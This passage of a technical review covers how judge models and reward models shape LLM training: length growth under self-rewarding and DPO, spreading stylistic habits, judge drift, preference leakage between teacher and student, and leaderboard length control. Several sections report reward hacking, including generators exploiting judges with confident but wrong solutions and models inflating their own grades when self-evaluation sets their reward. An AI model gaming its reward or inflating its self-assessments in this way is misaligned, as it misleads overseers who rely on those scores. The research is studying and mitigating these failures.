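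Without a length penalty, answers grew 2.7-fold over the two rounds with the reward model, from an average of about 2,060 characters after the first round to about 5,600 by the third. That was nearly three times the length of GPT-4's answers, and some of the extra text was meaningless repetition. The raw win rate against GPT-4 was 57.6% and the length-controlled rate was 45.5%. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 12%, but in its results table 12 points is the gap between the two.) Answers from Yuan and colleagues' models grew 2.3-fold in two rounds of self-rewarding. The starting models and training data differed too much to tell from these ratios which kind of judge lengthens answers more, but the outside judge clearly didn't prevent the growth.

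Liu, Zhou and colleagues then added a length term to DPO. The DPO loss applies $\sigma$ to a number that measures how far training has already separated the chosen answer from the rejected one. They added

$$\alpha\,\big(|y_w|-|y_l|\big)$$

to that number, where $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers in tokens and $\alpha=0.02$. At the start of a round the original number is zero. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the new term is 2, and the pair's push on the model is about a quarter of its usual strength. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the push is nearly 1.8 times its usual strength. The model still learns from every pair, but it learns more when the shorter answer won.

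With this penalty, answers stayed near 2,000 characters from the second round on. The length-controlled win rate reached 50.5%, five points higher than without the penalty, but the raw win rate was seven points lower. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, one round of DPO scored 22.1%, while three rounds scored 18.1% without the penalty and 20.7% with it. GPT-4 supplied the rankings behind the reward model and also judged AlpacaEval, so part of the AlpacaEval gain may reflect a closer fit to GPT-4's preferences.

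A reward can also come from the model's own probabilities, with no written verdict. After DPO training, the quantity

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

measures how much more likely the training made an answer, and it can serve as a score. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, had a model write 16 answers to each prompt and used this score to pick the best and worst. The winners were 1,031 characters longer than the losers on average.

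Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that the preference for length comes from human annotators who favor verbose answers, but their plot of the original preference data shows almost no length difference between chosen and rejected answers. Part of the effect comes from the reward formula. For answers sampled from the trained model, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is a KL divergence, and each additional token adds zero or more on average. Longer answers therefore tend to get more reward regardless of content. A plain log-probability favors short answers, so two scores computed from the same model can push length in opposite directions.

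As a correction, Chen, Liu and colleagues subtracted a penalty for each character and searched for the value that brought the average difference closest to zero. It fell to −21 characters. They tested the correction in one round of training on Zephyr, another 7-billion-parameter model, both with newly generated pairs alone and with half the pairs taken from the original preference data:

| Length correction | Mean length, new pairs only | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Mean length, half original pairs | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
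|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,570 | 13.3 | 2,600 | 15.9 |
| Balanced | 2,109 | 18.9 | 1,848 | 19.0 |
| Twice as strong | 876 | 14.4 | 1,185 | 14.9 |

Doubling the correction made answers shorter and worse, even by a measure intended to favor neither long nor short answers. Without the correction, adding original pairs didn't shorten answers. Unlike the outside text in the two-answer example, the original pairs were almost balanced in length, so training on them did little to favor shorter answers.

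### One generator under different judges

The studies so far differ in too many ways for their judges to be compared. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base, under five different judges with the same prompts and rubrics. It used *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, here eight, and is trained to make answers that score above the group's average more likely. Each judge read an answer and its whole rubric and returned a single rating. The training omitted one of the usual limits on drift, a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

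The main test was HealthBench, the medical benchmark. The researchers used all 3,931 English prompts for the main results and allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens. They measured length on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, with answers cut off at 1,024 tokens, or roughly 4,000 characters.

| Judge during training | Mean length (characters) | Answers reaching 4,000 characters (%) | Score, short limit | Score, long limit |
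|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,610 | 4.2 | 0.266 | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16.3 | 0.310 | 0.296 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 42.9 | 0.296 | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76.4 | 0.317 | 0.338 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 4,742 | 97.0 | 0.208 | 0.322 |
| Qwen3-235B | not reported | not reported | not reported | 0.309 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with length penalty | 1,815 | 0.2 | 0.314 | not reported |
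| GPT-4o-mini, LoRA training | 1,629 | 1.4 | 0.295 | not reported |

Answers became roughly two to three times as long when the reward came from each of four judges outside the generator's family. Training had the same 1,024-token limit, so these figures may understate how strongly answers tend to lengthen. Some of the growth was probably useful, because a longer answer can meet more of a rubric's criteria, and every trained model scored higher than the starting one under the long limit. But the longest answers and the best answers came from models trained with different judges.

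Liu, Harrington and colleagues report that a length penalty kept answers short "with no reward loss". The model scored 0.314 with the penalty and 0.296 without it, but both scores were measured under a short length limit, and 43% of the unpenalized answers reached or nearly reached that limit. Cutting answers off can lower scores substantially. The model trained under GPT-oss-120B scored 0.208 with the short limit, worse than before training, and 0.322 with the long one. The unpenalized GPT-4o-mini model scored 0.339 when its answers had room to finish. The penalized model's short answers would have gained little from extra room, so the penalty may have lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.03. This estimate is rough because the two sets of prompts differ.

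The last row of the table shows that answer length depends on the training method as well as the judge. LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources than full training, adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With the same judge, LoRA kept answers almost at their original length, and its score under the short limit was nearly the same as that of full training.

In other experiments, swapping the training judge also changed answer length more than quality. In *QUBRIC* (2026), training with a 32-billion-parameter judge, with Qwen3-235B or with Claude Sonnet produced models of similar quality. The Sonnet judge rewarded longer answers, and more of the resulting model's outputs reached the token limit. *DRT* (2026), which trained models to reason about images, repeated a 200-step run with different judges and found that accuracy changed little but output length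 varied more.

Training can also shift answers, in ways other than length, towards what a particular judge scores highly. GPT-4o-mini graded HealthBench in the rubric study, so Liu, Harrington and colleagues had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, regrade the same answers. The score of the model trained under GPT-4o-mini fell by 3.1 points out of 100, and that of the model trained under the larger GPT-4o fell by 5.1. Scores for models trained under the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen judges fell by 0.7 to 2.0 points. The first two models seem to have learned some features that GPT judges in particular score highly. The generator was a Qwen model, so it learned these features without belonging to the judge's family. Some of the differences may be due to chance, though, because there was only one HealthBench run per judge.

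### Habits other than length

Training can also spread phrases and themes, which are harder to measure than length. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on two tasks. In one, it replied to patients as a counselor, with a reward model fitted to psychologists' choices between replies. In the other, it wrote short stories, with a reward model fitted to human preferences between stories. Neither reward model was trained on Qwen's own verdicts.

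Over 200 training steps, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for. Replies also became longer. The scores the reward models gave kept rising, while scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell.

These habits are hard for an ordinary judge to detect because it grades one answer at a time. A single reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, and the judge has no access to the thousands of others that open the same way. If the opening earns even a slightly higher reward, training can reinforce it across many prompts. Baldo and colleagues trained on several turns of a conversation to give the reward model the model's earlier replies as context, but the benchmark score still declined.

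The remedy is a list of penalties that grows during training. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to reward. It can add one penalty at a time, such as one for asking several questions at once. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. Penalties drop off the list when no sampled answer triggers them any more.

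| Benchmark | Reward model only, best → final | With penalties, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling (MindEval, 1 to 6) | 3.69 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 3.80 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench Creative Writing, 0 to 100) | 58.9 → 54.8 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

"Okay" openings also became more common in the penalized run until a penalty specifically covered them, which is good evidence that the penalties suppressed the habit. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the benchmarks, so it might have given higher scores for removing the habits it had penalized. Two other judges graded the counseling conversations and found a similar advantage for the penalized run, but about half of that advantage comes from one of the benchmark's five criteria, which assesses whether replies sound natural and avoid formulas. Stopping the unpenalized run at its best point would also have avoided much of the loss.

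Retraining the reward model worked less well. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs to its training data, in which the preferred reply avoided the known habits and the rejected one showed at least one of them. The new reward model was about as accurate on test data as the old one (78.6% against 78.5%), and the generator learned to exploit mostly different habits.

Training a model on its own judgments can also make one style of writing more common in its answers. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to argue about moral dilemmas taken from classic novels. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, then judged every pair in both orders using its current weights. The reward included a penalty for answers longer than the others in their group.

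Between the first and second pass through the prompts, the model's use of words such as "must" and "should" rose by 1.01 standard deviations. The rise was 0.26 after adjusting for answer length, which suggests that much of it came with longer answers despite the length penalty. "Because" and "even if" became less common. The reward favored words such as "must" and "should" more than any other stylistic feature measured, and features it favored more tended to increase more, with a correlation of 0.61. Bullet points were an exception, becoming more common although the reward slightly disfavored them.

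On separate tests, the model became more decisive. Reversing the order of the options changed its verdict on ambiguous dilemmas 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at matching fables with their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues didn't repeat the training with an unrelated judge, so it remains possible that many judges would reward the prescriptive style.

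### Whether resemblance to the judge matters

Answers grew longer when the reward came from the model's own verdicts, from a separate reward model, and from judges made by OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so a judge doesn't have to resemble the generator for answers to lengthen. Resemblance could still make them lengthen faster, or spread stylistic features that an unrelated judge would not reward. No published experiment appears to have tested this for length, formatting or fluency by training the same generator once under a related judge and once under an equally accurate unrelated one.

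The rubric study came close, because its fifth judge was a Qwen model grading a Qwen generator, but the results omit answer lengths for that judge. In describing the training curves, the paper mentions only Gemini as an exception to sustained growth, so answers probably got longer under the Qwen judge too, by an unknown amount.

*Grad2Reward* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct under its own judgments and under those of three larger models, including one from the Llama family. Benchmark scores were similar, but the comparison measured quality, not style. It also can't isolate the effect of a judge's resemblance to the generator, because the outside judges differed in size too. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) warns that a Qwen judge might train a Qwen model to use the family's phrasing, sentence lengths and ways of hedging. As a check, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2 grade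 the finished model's answers. Agreement between the two judges would show that both approve of the answers, but not how the model would have written if DeepSeek had judged it during training.

The closest experiment to the missing one concerns hidden preferences. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, to write lists of made-up words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the same model with an added preference for one animal, such as elephants. It rewarded each list according to the probability it assigned to the text. A paired run differed only in which animal the judge preferred. The lists never named either animal, and the model in training received none of the judge's words.

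After 80 steps, Kim and Choi tested whether the two trained models differed in their preferences between the two animals. The models differed reliably, and in the same direction as their judges, in 18 of 46 versions of the experiment. When the researchers mixed the two judges' scores so that only the shared part remained, the effect disappeared in both versions they tested, although the model changed as much as before.

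They then exchanged the judges, so that the Qwen model judged the Llama model and vice versa. The preference didn't transfer reliably in any of the 46 versions, or in 16 further tests with judges of 8 billion parameters, some of them from the generator's own family. Because each small model served as both a related and an unrelated judge, a difference in the judges' general ability can't easily explain the result. The outside judges' scores did reflect the preference, but these judges favored different lists, and rewarding those lists didn't shift the generator's own preference in the same way.

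This is evidence that resemblance can matter, though for a narrow kind of preference. The effects were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the animals the models actually named changed in only two versions. The judges also scored lists by probability instead of writing a verdict. When the judges were copies of the generator, the part of the reward unrelated to animals was almost identical to the generator's log-probability. That part of the reward made the generator's typical outputs more common, as the theory of log-probability rewards predicts.

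The results with made-up words also suggest why length may behave differently from a hidden preference. Every judge tended to favor words that shared letters with its preferred animal's name. Among the Qwen model's word lists, transfer tended to be greater in the versions where an outside judge's scores pointed most strongly towards the animal at the start of training. The number lists had no shared cue of this kind and did not show this pattern. Any judge can see length and bullet points, so two unrelated judges can reward them in the same answers. A preference that depends on the details of one model's probabilities is more likely to need a judge with nearly the same weights.

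## Training experiments: how the judge changes and passes on its preferences

Self-rewarding training updates the judge along with the generator, so the judge could become more accurate, more lenient or more biased toward its own style. Researchers can tell these changes apart by having the judge grade the same set of answers after each round and comparing its grades with an outside standard.

### Judging accuracy over rounds

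Yuan and colleagues ran part of this test, using human-written answers that people had ranked. An early stage, which trained the model on grading examples, raised the share of answer pairs it put in the human order from 65.1% to 78.7%. Self-rewarding then had a much smaller effect, raising the share to 80.4% after one round and 81.7% after two. Because the self-rewarding rounds contained no grading examples, Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general.

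A rise of three points is small for a test with roughly 500 pairs, where each percentage has a standard error of nearly two points. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct against the same source of human rankings and found no lasting improvement:

| Agreement with human rankings (%) | Llama 2 70B, self-rewarding | Llama-3-8B, self-rewarding with length control | Llama-3-8B, also trained to judge |
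|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 78.7 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Round 1 | 80.4 | 63.0 | 57.7 |
| Round 2 | 81.7 | 64.1 | 66.6 |
| Round 3 | not run | 60.2 | 63.4 |
| Round 4 | not run | 61.5 | 63.0 |

The two studies may count ties differently, so their trends are more comparable than their levels. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the decline after round 2 to the model's own answers growing less like the human-written ones in the test. On answers from the starting model, the agreement with GPT-4 of the model trained to judge did rise, from 51.5% to 57.4%. But that test had only 170 pairs, and agreement can also rise because two models have come to prefer the same style.

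In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran three rounds of self-rewarding on Mistral-7B and found a much less reliable judge. They compared the model's written verdicts with its DPO reward, which measures how much training has raised an answer's probability. The two favored different answers in about half the pairs, the rate expected by chance. On the previous round's training pairs, the DPO reward mostly reproduces the earlier judge's labels, so the current judge was contradicting the earlier one about half the time.

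A judge this inconsistent can entrench only the few preferences it does apply consistently. A preference for length may have been one of them, since the model's answers still grew 24% longer.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues also used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Mistral-7B's written verdicts were right about 50% of the time, and those of its instruction-trained version about 60%. Verdicts were more accurate when they agreed with the DPO reward. But for the instruction-trained version, the accuracy of these verdicts gradually fell over the rounds. This looks like judge drift, although the verdicts and the reward may have agreed on different pairs each round.

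Their remedy penalizes disagreement between the two scores and trains only on pairs where they agree. With it, the instruction-trained model's length-controlled win rate rose from 22.1% to 35.0%, while ordinary self-rewarding left it at about 24%. *CREAM* (2024) also reports steadier gains over rounds after adding a consistency term to self-rewarding. But consistency methods, like averaging repeated scores, can't remove a preference that both of a model's scores share.

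### A more generous judge

The clearest evidence that a judge changed comes from *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, whose main method trains a model on its own judgments as well as its answers. For each prompt, the method selects the answer whose 11 scores vary most. The model then acts as a "meta-judge", comparing pairs of the judgments behind those scores, in both orders, to decide which is more accurate. The judgments with the best and worst records become the chosen and rejected examples in a DPO pair.

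After one round of this training, the meta-judge had developed strong habits:

| Meta-judge's choice | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment with the higher score | 63.0 | 97.7 |
| The judgment in first position, all pairs | 43.9 | 68.1 |
| The judgment in first position, equal scores | 47.8 | 87.8 |
| The judgment in first position, different scores | 41.1 | 56.2 |

Training a judge with a meta-judge that nearly always prefers the higher score leads the judge to give higher scores. The judge's average score rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. Each version of the judge scored answers from the same starting model, so better answers can't explain the rise. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds and report that the preference for first position prevented further improvement in the third.

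Rising scores make answers harder to tell apart because the scale stops at 5. Suppose one answer would have scored 4.0 and another 4.8. If the judge starts scoring 0.6 points higher, they get 4.6 and 5.0, and the gap halves. Answers that would have scored 4.5 and 4.9 now both get 5.0. Ordinary self-rewarding discards tied pairs, so training loses the distinctions between good answers first. In this experiment, the judge partly made up for the lost range by giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions called for whole points.

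None of these figures measures self-preference. The meta-judge compared judgments of the same answer, and the average scores don't include answers from other models. The judge may have raised its scores equally for all models, which wouldn't change how it ranks answers except near the top of the scale, where scores have little room to rise. A test for growing self-preference would have each round's judge score the same two sets of answers, one from the starting model and one from unrelated models of similar quality. None of these studies reports such a test.

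A model has an even more direct reason to inflate its own grades when they determine its reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three tasks. ("Wireheading" means manipulating the measurement instead of doing the task better.) Grades rose substantially without matching gains in accuracy, especially in summarization, where quality is harder to define. When the grades no longer affected the reward, inflation fell, but some overconfidence remained.

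### Rising reward and collapsing accuracy

A model can also learn to exploit a judge that has hardly changed. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics without using the known answers. An evaluator read each solution with the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". In the main runs, the model being trained was its own evaluator, so the evaluator changed with every update. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training with known answers.

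When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others included the claim that "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". The generator had learned to use confident wording, which earned reward even when the mathematics was wrong.

The evaluator's changing weights may not have caused this. In a comparison of evaluators, a frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the live one. Accuracy also peaked and then declined under two other frozen evaluators, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, much as the gold score did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The live evaluator could still have deteriorated during the longer run.

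Averaging the rewards from four evaluators didn't prevent the collapse either. The panel consisted of the live generator and frozen versions of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. It should be hard to exploit, because the reward averages the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities, so one very low probability reduces it sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 95% and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is −1.19. If all four give it 50%, the reward is higher, at −0.69. The generator evidently found wording that most of the panel rated highly, so the evaluators must have shared some weaknesses.

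Rentschler and Roberts prevented the collapse by putting the correct answer in the evaluator's prompt for a small share of problems. Accuracy stayed stable when they did this for 10% of problems and declined only slightly at 1%. They suggest that these examples anchor the evaluator's standard of correctness.

The way the method calculates updates may also help to explain why so few problems with known answers were enough. As in GRPO, training compares each solution's reward with the average for its group, here six solutions to the same problem. If the evaluator has become so lenient that it gives every solution a 95% to 99% chance of being correct, the rewards differ by at most 0.04 and the update is weak. If the evaluator is shown the answer and gives the one correct solution 99% and the five wrong ones 0.1%, the correct solution's reward is about 5.7 above the average, more than a hundred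 times the largest difference in the first case. One problem with a known answer could therefore outweigh many problems without one.

This remedy is harder to apply to style, because no answer key exists for how an essay should sound. Rentschler and Roberts warn that their method "may entrench prevailing norms or stylistic preferences", but they didn't measure whether it does.

### Preferences passed on through text

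Developers often use one strong model to write training examples for a smaller "student" model and then to grade the student. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025; ICLR 2026) argue that this inflates the student's scores because the student has picked up the style of the judge or of a related model. A judge can therefore favor a student from a different model family much as it would favor a model from its own.

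The paper distinguishes three ways the judge can be related to the model that wrote the examples. They can be the same model, one can descend from the other through further training or through training on its output, or they can belong to the same family, as two GPT models do.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. They then compared the students in pairs, with the two models that had taught them as judges. Let $a_1$ be the first student's win rate when its own teacher judges and $b_1$ its win rate when the other teacher judges, with $a_2$ and $b_2$ the same for the second student. The preference leakage score is equivalent to

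$$\mathrm{PLS}=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_1-b_1}{a_1+b_1}+\frac{a_2-b_2}{a_2+b_2}\right).$$

If each student wins 60% of the time under its own teacher and 40% under the other, the score is 20%. For evenly matched students with no ties, the score equals the gap between the two win rates. The same gap produces a higher score when one student is much stronger. If that student wins 80% of the time on average, the score is 56% higher than for an even match.

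| Teachers and judges | Score with Mistral-7B students (%) | Score with Qwen-2.5-14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

The score compares verdicts on the same two students, so a student's general strength can't be mistaken for bias. But it measures disagreement between two judges, without an outside standard to show which judge is wrong. Both large effects involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may write so similarly that neither favors its own student over the other's, or Gemini may reward different qualities than the other two do.

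Li and colleagues then varied the relationship, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair:

| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the examples | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Writer had learned from the judge's text, same prompts | 19.3 |
| Writer had learned from the judge's text, new prompts | 22.3 |
| Same family and series | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 2.8 |

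In the second and third rows, GPT-4o or Gemini taught one Mistral model, which then taught another. The original teacher's preference was almost as strong after the extra generation, although nobody had selected text for its style. The last row is harder to interpret because the judges were older models, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0, whose verdicts may have been more random. That would lower the score even if the underlying bias were the same.

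Judges didn't need to recognize their students' answers to favor them. When asked to pick their own student's answer from a pair, the three judges were right between 30% and 52% of the time, no better than guessing. A small classifier could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, so the judges had left detectable traces in the writing of the students they taught.

Some of those traces were stylistic. The score for the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, and to 9.8% when their formatting was removed. For the Llama and Gemini students, either change lowered the score only from about 19% to about 15%. Any rewriting by a single model would make the answers more alike, so these reductions may overstate the role of style.

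A smaller test did use human preferences as the standard. GPT-4 judged pairs of answers in which one came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. The rate at which GPT-4 chose the student's answer when people preferred the other one was 17.8 points higher than the rate of the opposite mistake. Telling the judge about the problem didn't help, but adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points. The test had no unrelated judge for comparison, so GPT-4's general tastes could account for some of the original gap.

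### Preferences passed on through verdicts and rubrics

A teacher model seems to pass on its preferences more strongly through the answers it writes than through its verdicts on other models' answers. When the GPT-4o and Gemini teachers only chose between answers that other models had written, and the students learned from those choices through DPO, the preference leakage score was 5.2%. It was 23.6% when the students trained on the teachers' own answers. This comparison is rough because the two kinds of training also differ in other ways. It also covers only one round of DPO, and the effect of a consistent preference could build up over more rounds.

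Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, found some evidence of such a build-up. The judge was a copy of the student with an added preference for one animal, as in Kim and Choi's animal experiments. But this student trained on the judge's choices between number sequences rather than on its scores. The student's preference shifted towards that animal, and in some cases a second round strengthened the effect. The judge stayed the same, so these results show its fixed preference accumulating in the student. Kim and Choi also tested judges that liked rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of these traits appeared in the student's answers.

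Changing a judge's instructions can also shift its preferences, even when its weights stay the same. During training, Rentschler and Roberts gave a generator each problem with the correct answer. When the judge was asked whether the answer was correct, the generator learned to justify whatever answer it received, including wrong ones in later tests. When the judge was asked instead whether the solution led logically from the problem to an answer, the generator mostly ignored wrong answers and was over 80% accurate.

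*When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) finds that smaller changes in a rubric's wording can also bias the judge. Some edits that looked like ordinary refinements and kept the same criteria lowered the judge's accuracy in a particular subject area by as much as 27.9%, while leaving its performance on standard benchmarks intact. Models trained on the judge's verdicts then acquired the same bias.

An overall benchmark can easily miss such a shift. If the affected area makes up 5% of the test questions, a 20-point drop there lowers the overall score by only one point. Developers who revise a rubric between training rounds would therefore need to recheck the judge in each area where they use it. The study shows that a shifted preference can persist in a trained model, but not that it grows with each round.

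### Retraining as users change

Users can shape later models by staying or leaving, because their questions supply prompts for new training data. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) simulated this over repeated rounds of training. Each model wrote training text for the next, while the researchers steadily reduced the share of prompts from one group to imitate users losing interest. The basic loop has no judge, so the biases they measured are not self-preference or a preference for a writing style.

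In the main task, the model continued news articles, and a classifier labeled each continuation as left- or right-leaning. The share of left-leaning articles in the training data fell over the rounds. On a balanced test set, Llama-3.1-8B produced these shares of right-leaning continuations:

| Training text and starting weights | Start (%) | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
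| Model-written, continuing from the latest model | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.1 | 71.4 |
| Model-written, restarting from the base model | 55.9 | 62.2 | 64.8 | 64.9 |
| Human-written, continuing from the latest model | 55.9 | 57.3 | 59.8 | 59.8 |
| Human-written, restarting from the base model | 55.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 60.9 |

The changing mix of articles explains only part of the increase. When training continued from the latest model, the share rose by about four points with human-written text in the same changing mix, and by more than 15 points with model-written text. Restarting from the base model each round limited the increase, as it did when Roe and colleagues trained models on their predecessors' text.

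Bias decreased in a mathematics task, where the accuracy gap between easy and hard problems narrowed, but overall accuracy also fell. In another task, the model's preference for non-creative answers increased, though keeping the original human data in the training set largely prevented this. For the news task, keeping the earlier data only slowed the political shift. It worked better to generate several continuations of each article and favor those that were fluent and resembled the human author's text.

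## Evidence from public leaderboards and released models

In training experiments, a model can pick up its judge's preferences within a few rounds. It is harder to tell whether this has happened in released models, because developers rarely disclose which judges or reward models they used in training. A new release also usually combines changes to data, training methods and intended behavior, so if its answers are longer, the cause could be a model judge, human raters or a product decision.

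Public leaderboards cover dozens of released models over several years. Unlike laboratory tests, they also reflect how developers respond when a score affects a model's reputation, but they can't establish causation.

### AlpacaEval's length control

AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline, did not correct for length at first because people had also preferred longer answers in the data its creators analyzed. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), once it became a leaderboard, AI systems could exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that human preferences would probably not have allowed.

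To measure the problem, they asked models to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, and separately to answer in as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise → detailed (%) | Change (points) | Length-controlled win rate, concise → detailed (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 64.3 | +41.4 | 41.9 → 51.6 | +9.7 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | +15.2 | 18.2 → 30.3 | +12.1 |
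| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 23.2 | +13.8 | 21.6 → 33.8 | +12.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 24.6 | +10.9 | 23.0 → 23.2 | +0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 12.8 | +5.4 | 15.8 → 22.0 | +6.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers varied by 41 points depending on the instruction it was given. Claude 2.1's win rate was 15.7% with no added instruction and rose by almost nine points when it was asked for more detail.

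The length-controlled figures come from a regression that predicts the judge's choice on each prompt $x$:

$$P(\text{model wins})=\sigma\Big(\theta+\phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s}+\psi\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta\ell$ is how much longer its answer is, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length affects this model's chances. The last term adjusts for the prompt's difficulty. The tanh function makes each further increase in length count for less, so the first standard deviation adds 0.76 and the second adds 0.20. Setting $\Delta\ell$ to zero gives the estimated win rate at equal length. Suppose a model's answers are always one standard deviation longer, $\phi=1$, and the other terms add up to −0.4. Its raw win rate is 59%, but its length-controlled rate is 40%.

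The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, but less well for the other models. The range for the older GPT-4 narrowed only from 13.8 to 12.2 points, and the range for GPT-3.5 widened slightly. Some of the remaining difference may be deserved, since a concise answer can leave out useful information.

Length control also changed the ranking. The older GPT-4, whose answers averaged 1,140 characters, rose 20 places. Three systems named after PairRM, a small model that ranks answers, each fell eight places. Their answers averaged between 2,195 and 2,616 characters. Dubois and colleagues note that such losses fit the hypothesis that open models had exploited the judge's length bias. PairRM may have favored long answers during training, or the developers may have chosen the versions that did best on AlpacaEval, but we can't tell which from the leaderboard.

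Correcting the ranking for length raised its rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The increase falls just short of conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The votes were not adjusted for length, so the higher correlation suggests that GPT-4 Turbo had rewarded length more than people did, but it doesn't show that the corrected ranking measures quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) found that LLM judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

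Removing the effect of length can also remove credit for content. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* finds that longer answers win largely because they contain more information. It proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length instead of adjusting the result afterwards.

A developer can also exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues kept GPT-4's answers whole only where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The regression attributed the short answers' losses to their length, which raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. Restricting the size of $\phi$ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

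Controlling for length does not remove self-preference. When Dubois and colleagues had three different judges rank five models, the judges agreed on the order but differed on the gaps. Compared with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus gave itself a win rate 2.9 points higher and gave three other models win rates 5.6 points lower on average. Mistral Large gave itself 12.8 points more and the others 6.9 more. Both judges therefore favored themselves by roughly 6 to 9 points relative to the others, though GPT-4 Turbo's own preferences affect the comparison.

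Differences of that size matter when models have similar scores, as the lower-ranked models on HealthBench do. Awuni and colleagues measured a family preference of 6.7 points, which is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in AlpacaEval's top ten. The median gap there is 1.09 points.

### Style control on Arena

People cast the votes on Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), so any style effects in those votes don't come from model judges.

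The site's operators estimated those effects in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) models the log-odds that model A beats model B as

$$\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k,$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the models' strengths, $z_k$ is the difference in style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is that feature's effect on votes. Each difference is relative to the two answers' total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts for far more than 520 against 500. The features are length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

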